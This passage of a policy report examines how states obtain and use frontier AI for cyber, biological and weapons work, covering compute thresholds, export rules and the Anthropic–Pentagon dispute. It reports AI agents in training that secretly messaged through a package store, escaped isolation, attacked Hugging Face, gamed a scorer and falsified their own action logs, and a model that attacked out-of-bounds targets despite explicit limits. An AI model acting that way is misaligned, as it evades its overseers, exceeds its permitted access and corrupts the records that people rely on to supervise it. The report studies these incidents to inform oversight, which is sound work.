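How much the controls limit even that is open to dispute. Luong finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with leading Western models despite their shortage of compute, partly because they publish their work and build on one another's. The controls also cannot withdraw models that are already public. An army that has downloaded Qwen can adapt it indefinitely, though the model will fall further behind if nobody has the compute to train a successor. The Pentagon can buy as many American chips as its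 budget allows, so its access to the best models depends more on its relations with the companies that train them.

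## Building capabilities that civilian safety rules treat as dangerous

An army may want AI abilities that companies try to contain, although some of its uses, such as translation and drafting reports, involve nothing that a safety policy restricts. If tests show that a model is good at breaking into computers or helping people make weapons, the company's policy calls for tighter security and fewer users, but an intelligence agency may see the same result as a reason to buy the model.

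A state can build a capability that civilian safety rules treat as dangerous itself, by training a model or modifying an open-weight one. It can also ask a company for a version of its model with fewer restrictions. Much more is publicly known about the versions companies supply, because companies announce some of them and journalists have reported on others.

### Cyber operations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger levels for several kinds of ability and the safeguards each level requires. A model reaches the highest cyber level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

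GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has placed at this level. In early August, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached it, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed that it had, partly because Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful cyber requests and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, was to get access next. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also block legitimate work.

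A model that refuses to do what the Critical definition describes is of little use to a signals intelligence agency, which employs people to do much of that work. Its staff break into foreign networks to collect information, and in wartime they may help to disable those networks. They also look for flaws in their own country's systems before an enemy finds them.

Outside evaluators disagree somewhat about how capable Astra is. The security company Irregular found that it could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Evading detection matters to spies because an intrusion loses much of its value once the target notices it.

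The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, later tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

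AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. They may better indicate what a government user could do with the safeguards off. But the simulated network had no security staff watching it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

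An agency that removed the safeguards would also have to worry that the model might attack unintended targets. AISI simulated security tests in which some targets were out of bounds. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

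OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. When OpenAI gave the models a chance to attack the systems around a test instead of solving the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. The two sets of tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results may be right. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that another AI model simulated every action, and AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently if it noticed the simulation. Even so, a military commander would have reason to worry about a model that might attack an ally's software without orders.

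### Government access to restricted models

The best-documented case of government access involves Mythos, a family of Anthropic models with strong cyber abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it considered wider release too dangerous. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using it (*Scoop*, 2026), even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access through AISI.

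Most organisations with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos were searching their own systems for flaws. The NSA reportedly began the same way, then tested Microsoft's systems (TechRepublic, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). The Financial Times later reported that the agency had started using the model offensively. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays that about six Anthropic staff were helping inside the agency, while TechRepublic describes the NSA as only exploring offensive use. Both accounts draw on the same report from unnamed sources. The NSA's access is therefore better established than its offensive use. It is not publicly known whether the agency's version has fewer safeguards than other customers' versions.

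Companies have openly offered less restricted models to vetted users. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber was fine-tuned to refuse fewer legitimate security requests, according to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a third-party summary of the programme. OpenAI first offered it to vetted security vendors and researchers. Without any training, a company can also switch off the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, or change the contract to permit more uses.

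Governments can lose access to a supplier's models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to ensure compliance, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the disruption reached the NSA. Some organisations regained access later that month with the government's permission, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). The risk of such disruptions gives agencies that rely on a supplier a reason to build their own models.

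States can also use commercial models without the developer's consent. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. States may soon have less need to do this. The NCSC expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI finds that open releases lag the most capable models by four to six months. If the NCSC is right, company safeguards will add only months to the time a state needs to get these abilities.

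### Biological and chemical defence

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a model as High risk if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It treats a model as Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself using laboratory equipment.

States have a legitimate interest in some of the same knowledge. Defence laboratories develop vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, so their scientists need to know how a disease spreads and which changes to the pathogen would make a vaccine ineffective. A commercial model may refuse to answer these questions even when the work is defensive.

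There is little public evidence of how governments use AI for this work. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) claims that the US government helped write the access programme for the biological capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If true, this would show official interest, but not that a military laboratory uses the model. Claims that a state is using AI to design biological weapons are inferred from the state's past programmes and the models' general abilities.

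Chemistry offers a clearer example of how similar defensive and offensive work can be. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, a government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, asked a small American drug-design company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, how its technology could be misused. The company changed its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on an in-house server, the software proposed about 40,000. The company made none of them, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. The exercise was defensive, but an attacker could have run the same search.

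### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Preparedness Framework has no danger level for this ability, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not include it among the four risks that every provider of the most capable models must assess. Companies restrict it mainly through their terms of use.

Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the Pentagon's use of Claude, covering fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are not "reliable enough" for such weapons, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The concern about cyber and biology is nearly the opposite, since companies restrict models there because they work too well. A military can reply that it is better placed to judge reliability, because it tests weapons and is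 responsible for how soldiers use them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

The Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes" and in March declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that a federal appeals court upheld one of the two designations in September and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts a November CNBC interview in which Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also rule out weapons development and battlefield management. These categories are broader than autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons development could stop an engineer from using Claude to check the software of an ordinary missile.

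Armies openly use small AI models on drones. It is much less clear whether any army lets a large general-purpose model choose targets and fire without a person's approval. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, but support can mean planning or analysing intelligence, while people decide whether to attack.

### The defensive argument and two precedents

Governments justify much of this work by arguing that they cannot test a defence without a realistic threat. For example, AISI, a public safety body, needed a version of Astra that ordinary customers cannot have, because it could not have measured what Astra can do to a protected network if the model had refused to attack. The NCSC then used the result to urge British organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. If no government had been able to run such tests, defenders would have had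 to rely on the developer's own account of its model.

Critics object that outsiders cannot tell this work from preparation for an attack. In the sequence reported at the NSA, searching the agency's own network, a Microsoft product and a foreign ministry for flaws takes the same model and much the same skill. The searches differ in whose system is examined and what the agency does with the flaws it finds. Reporting the flaws to the manufacturer makes everyone who installs the repair safer, while keeping them for the agency's own attacks leaves everyone else who uses the product exposed.

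The NSA once found a flaw in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows, built an attack tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency reportedly warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the following month. In May, attackers whom the US and British governments linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's public hospital trusts.

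The NSA shared the blame with the many organisations that had not installed a patch available for two months, but its secrecy had left them exposed for years before the patch was released. A stolen cyber model could do more lasting damage than a stolen tool, because it could keep finding new flaws after companies had fixed the old ones. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised users have already gained access to Mythos through a contractor, though this does not show that anyone copied the model.

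The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is an example of a treaty that relies on a state's declared purpose. Article I bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine. The treaty has no routine inspections, and negotiations on a protocol to add them collapsed in 2001.

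The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The programme stayed largely hidden until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

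Defensive work can also raise suspicion even when the state doing it is probably sincere. In 2001, press reports revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it would spread an agent. The tests used no live pathogens, and US officials considered them defensive. But while the Biological Weapons Convention makes an exception for agents held for protective purposes, it states no such exception in its ban on weapons designed to deliver them, so some officials doubted that the project was legal. If the Soviet Union had done the same, the United States would probably have called it a violation.

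An exception for defence can work better when inspectors can check it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, but the state must declare the sites that produce them and admit inspectors. The limit on quantity helps because a laboratory testing gas masks needs far less nerve agent than an army planning an attack. Limiting the number of copies of an AI model would not separate defence from attack in the same way, because one copy can serve both purposes and more are easy to make. An inspector would learn more from the agency's record of reporting flaws and its logs of which systems the model attacked, but those are among the documents an agency would least want to share.

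### What a compute threshold would reveal

In cyber operations, a threshold could reveal the creation of a new model as large as the leading commercial ones, if the law applied to whoever trained it. It would not reveal an existing model's conversion for attack, because a company can do this with light fine-tuning or by switching off classifiers. Nor would it count the attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it used a trillion parameters for each token, the run would take:

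2 × 10^12 × 7.31 × 10^7 ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is less than 1/60,000 of the EU threshold, and thresholds count training, not use.

The EU's general threshold of 10^25 FLOP is probably too high for biological models. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well below the EU threshold, but it would have been more than 20 times the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. A lower threshold like this could alert a regulator to a similar training run in a government laboratory, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the laboratory was designing vaccines or weapons. It would also miss chemical searches small enough to run on one server.

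Of these capabilities, autonomous weapons are the hardest to detect from training compute. Suppose an army trains a model to recognise vehicles in drone video, using 100,000 images and showing it each image 100 times. If the model needs 10^11 operations to process an image, and 3 × 10^11 to process it and learn from it, training takes 3 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could finish in about two and a half hours. A compute threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover civilian models such as those that count cars in a car park.

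## AI companies tied to the state

Few governments build large AI models without help from companies. Ownership, funding, a contract or legal compulsion can tie a company to a state, and many companies have several of these ties. Each type of tie has a different effect on whether civilian compute rules still apply to the company.

### Four kinds of tie

State ownership rarely exempts a company from compute rules. The EU's AI Act applies to public bodies as well as private firms, and California's SB 53 makes no exception for developers with government shareholders. Ownership has more effect on enforcement. Humain, a Saudi AI company founded in 2025, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is its chairman. A Saudi regulator that found a breach would have to act against the head of its own government. A foreign regulator would be freer to act, but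 only over models Humain supplied in that regulator's market.

Governments support AI companies with grants, minority shareholdings and time on public supercomputers. The compute thresholds do not depend on who paid for the training run, but this support gives a government some influence over what the company builds.

A contract can change a company's duties because some exclusions depend on what the AI is for. A company that trains a model only for an army can argue that the model is exempt from the AI Act, but selling an army access to a commercial model doesn't change the company's duties.

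A state can also compel a company to help. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. Courts have not settled whether the Act could be used to force a developer to hand over a model or remove its safeguards. A compelled company must still meet the duties that apply to the training run, but the state may forbid it to tell a regulator what happened to the model afterwards.

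Critics of Chinese AI firms often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as a reason to distrust all of them. The law is good evidence that Beijing could demand a firm's help, but not that it has done so in a particular case.

### Chinese, Gulf and French companies

The table separates ownership from what US officials allege and how each company has replied.

| Company | Owners and backers | Official allegation | Company's response |
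|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | Founder Liang Wenfeng controlled it in 2025 | In June 2025 an unnamed US official claimed that it willingly supported China's military and intelligence services | Did not respond to Reuters, which reported the claim |
| Zhipu (China) | Investors include Chinese local government funds | In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it for helping to modernise China's military | Said the decision had no factual basis |
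| iFlytek (China) | State-owned China Mobile is a major shareholder | In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to it over repression and surveillance in Xinjiang | Said the restrictions would not seriously affect its business |
| G42 (UAE) | Mubadala, Microsoft and others | In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee alleged links to Chinese military companies | Denied the allegation |

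The Chinese army's October 2024 request for Zhipu's models gives some independent support to the claim against the company. The restrictions on iFlytek concern the treatment of Muslim minorities, so they are not evidence that it works for the army.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the army's many requests for tools based on them do not establish a US official's claim that the company willingly helped the army.

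Even proven military links would not change DeepSeek's obligations under EU rules for its public models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold for additional duties. At this level, DeepSeek has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, whoever uses the model. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, have no compute threshold and apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a company builds only for the army.

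For the Gulf companies, American export licences matter more than any compute threshold. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, a cluster of that size at 35% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four days and 10^26 in 38 days. The US government can decide whether G42 gets the chips, but finding out whether G42 then uses them to train a model for a bank or for the security services is much harder.

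The Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon 180B, is a state developer because it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. The AI Act would still apply to it if it supplied a model commercially in the EU.

The French government has announced its military tie to Mistral, a Paris company that makes general-purpose models. A framework agreement from December 2025 lets the French armed forces use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The defence ministry's AI agency, which also runs the Asgard computer, oversees the agreement. The state bank Bpifrance holds a minority stake in Mistral. The AI Act covers Mistral's public models but not the armed forces' use of them.

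### How regulators decide who counts as military

BIS, the US export control agency, relies heavily on lists of named parties. Its Entity List covers parties that it suspects of illegal activity or of threatening national security, and its Military End-User List covers parties that support military uses, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply a listed party. Zhipu and iFlytek are both on the Entity List, which limits the American technology they can buy but sets no rules for the models they train.

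A listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS responded in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains that the rule extends the restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30% of a data-centre firm and another owned 20%, exporters would need a licence to supply the firm. The rule does not count government ownership as such, so Mubadala's shares in G42 would matter only if the US had listed Mubadala.

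The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS has not publicly given a substantive reason. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The treatment of a Chinese military supplier's subsidiaries therefore depends partly on that truce.

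Morrison Foerster describes a November 2026 rule on rented compute that classifies a subsidiary by where its parent company is headquartered. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, even if BIS has never listed either company.

The AI Act applies according to the purpose of each AI system, and the EU keeps no register of military companies under it. The US government can therefore classify a company as military while the EU treats it as civilian. If Zhipu offers a general-purpose model in the EU, it has the same duties as any other provider, and would have them even if the Chinese army were its largest customer.

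### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Contracts are the main tie between AI companies and the military in the United States. The May 2026 agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks do not change the eight suppliers' duties when they train their models. Anthropic was not one of the eight, although it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

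Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company permitted weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Emil Michael later complained that the terms rule out weapons development, but he may have been referring to a different version of them.

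In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026). Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's role in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as that month's capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials then questioned whether they could rely on Claude during military operations.

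Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

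Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Officials feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people could die as a result. The Pentagon also claimed that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon planned to do, but they would still have given a supplier a say in borderline cases.

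Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views, and that supply-chain laws are meant to target saboteurs. The company says openly that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it has no access to its models once they run in a national security system.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August in the case over section 3252 of the military code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists her three grounds: the government had retaliated against protected speech, had imposed what amounted to a permanent ban without notice or a hearing, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. By the time of the ruling, the government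 had abandoned its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models.

Lin also found the government's conduct inconsistent. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Using the act would have treated the company as essential to national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* adds that Lin cited the government's continuing talks about using Anthropic's Mythos model. She permanently blocked the designation but accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

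A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for treating Claude as such a risk. It considered training a model to refuse tasks to be manipulation, even if the developer has "noble intentions".

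The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that FASCSA requires before a ban, but considered the error harmless, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. It rejected the free speech claim because it thought the ban resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from the company's public advocacy.

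Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Her reading fits the other acts in the definition, which begins with sabotage. The majority's reading could cover almost any commercial model, since the major developers all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could then exclude any supplier it disagreed with. In the majority's favour, a refusal in combat can do the same damage whatever the developer's motive.

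Because the FASCSA designation survived, the California victory does little to help Anthropic with Pentagon contracts. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They argued that developers cannot keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

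A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

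The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic while the litigation continued. Its deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work was 30 September, according to Mondaq, and Vincent reported on 11 September that it was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

Other parts of the government can still buy from Anthropic. In December the company made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not disclosed how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

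### Terms of use as a limit on the state

Anthropic's terms could stop the Pentagon from using Claude in an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon could still build one with another model. The terms' force depended on how much the Pentagon needed Claude, which it replaced within months. Losing the work did not change Anthropic's duties under SB 53 or the AI Act, because those duties do not depend on having the Pentagon as a customer.

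Terms of use are also hard to enforce on a classified network, where the company cannot see what users do. Refusals that a developer trains into the model work without monitoring, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon treat them as grounds for exclusion. A supplier may be unable to withdraw the model after a breach, because the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 bans vendor shut-offs.

Limits would be harder to avoid if every leading supplier insisted on them. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the limits the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic. The two sets of limits may differ in their exact wording or in who decides whether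 a use is allowed, but outsiders cannot compare the full contracts.

OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A statute would apply no matter which model the Pentagon used, and a supplier could not weaken it to win a contract. The law would address Blanche's objection because elected legislators would set the limits.

### One model for two markets

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

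6 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The model's original training compute is twelve times the EU threshold and also exceeds the SB 53 threshold. The company sells the model in California and the EU, then fine-tunes a copy on 10 billion tokens of military text for a classified Pentagon network in Virginia. The fine-tuning takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the original training compute.

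| Duty | Model on public sale | Pentagon version |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No, if the company never supplies this version in the EU |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents (EU) | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | Yes | The company still needs one, but may redact it to protect national security |
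| Publish a report on the model and tell California about critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Yes | Only where this does not strictly conflict with the Pentagon contract |
| Obtain a licence to export chips | Only if it sends controlled chips abroad | No, because the network is in the United States |

If the company had trained the model only for the Pentagon, the EU duties would not apply, because it would have placed nothing on the EU market. SB 53 would still apply to the company.

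When a company bases its civilian and military products on the same model, the European Commission can learn how much compute the original training took and see the company's safety test results. Those results are a reasonable guide to the abilities the military version started with, but not to what fine-tuning for military use changed.

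## The risks of developing advanced AI in secret

If a government trained a frontier model at a classified site, it might not report the model to any regulator, and few people outside the programme would know the model existed. No government is publicly known to have done this. The evidence about the risks comes from AI companies, older secret weapons programmes and experiments.

### The case for secrecy

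The strongest argument for secret state development is protection against theft. Anyone who copies a model's parameters gets the result of the whole training run. A company with many employees, contractors and cloud customers must guard against theft through any of them, while a classified site admits only cleared staff, keeps its network off the internet and can call on counter-intelligence officers.

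A government has no customers waiting for the next release, and it can use a dangerous model internally without ever offering it to the public. It also has a chain of command, so a particular officer can order a training run to stop and has to answer for the consequences if it continues.

The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of an American one. Attackers also stole EternalBlue, a tool for hacking Windows computers, from the NSA. Classified sites are probably still harder to steal from than AI companies, but their secrecy may exclude legislators and independent scientists more reliably than it excludes foreign spies.

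### Losing control with few outsiders watching

A developer can lose control of a model gradually. Training rewards the model for completing tasks, and it learns to cheat or to get around restrictions. Staff notice some early signs but do not connect them. Then they give the model harder tasks and more computing power, and it does damage before anyone stops it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign of the incident came on 12 May 2026, when an agent in training at OpenAI left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. On 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet.

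One OpenAI team noticed such activity in late May. But the leaders who handled an outage of the package store in early July did not realise that agents were using it as a message board. Engineers rebuilt the store, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

Within days, the agents had set up a new message board and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after a security alert, connected its agents to the attack the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

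OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that the goal was to steal test solutions. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which is a risk for any developer that relies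 on such records to supervise its models.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says that any other removals important to the conclusions are noted in the text. OpenAI initially planned for two days on site but later invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. METR also acknowledges considering whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

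If the developer had been a classified government laboratory, Hugging Face would still have noticed and announced the attack, because it had its own security staff. The laboratory might have traced the attack to its own agents, but it would have had strong reasons not to say so, since this would have revealed the programme and what its model could do. The public would have known only that an unidentified AI had attacked a company. Other developers would not have learned how the agents communicated or that the agents had falsified records, so they could not have checked their own systems for the same problems.

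Secrecy might also make such an accident more likely. At OpenAI, one team's observations in May did not reach the people who needed them in July. Classified programmes deliberately limit what each group knows, which makes this kind of failure harder to avoid.

A properly isolated network would have protected Hugging Face, as supporters of state development can point out, because the agents reached the internet through a package store that was connected to it. Isolation would have protected the laboratory less, since it does not prevent attacks on machines inside the network. OpenAI's agents also gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

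Secret organisations can also manage dangerous technology well. The US Navy inspects its nuclear reactors strictly and has operated them since the 1950s without a publicly known reactor accident. The Soviet nuclear weapons programme was much less safe. A waste tank exploded at its Mayak plutonium plant in 1957, and the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. A classified AI laboratory could resemble either, depending largely on whether its inspectors could stop work.

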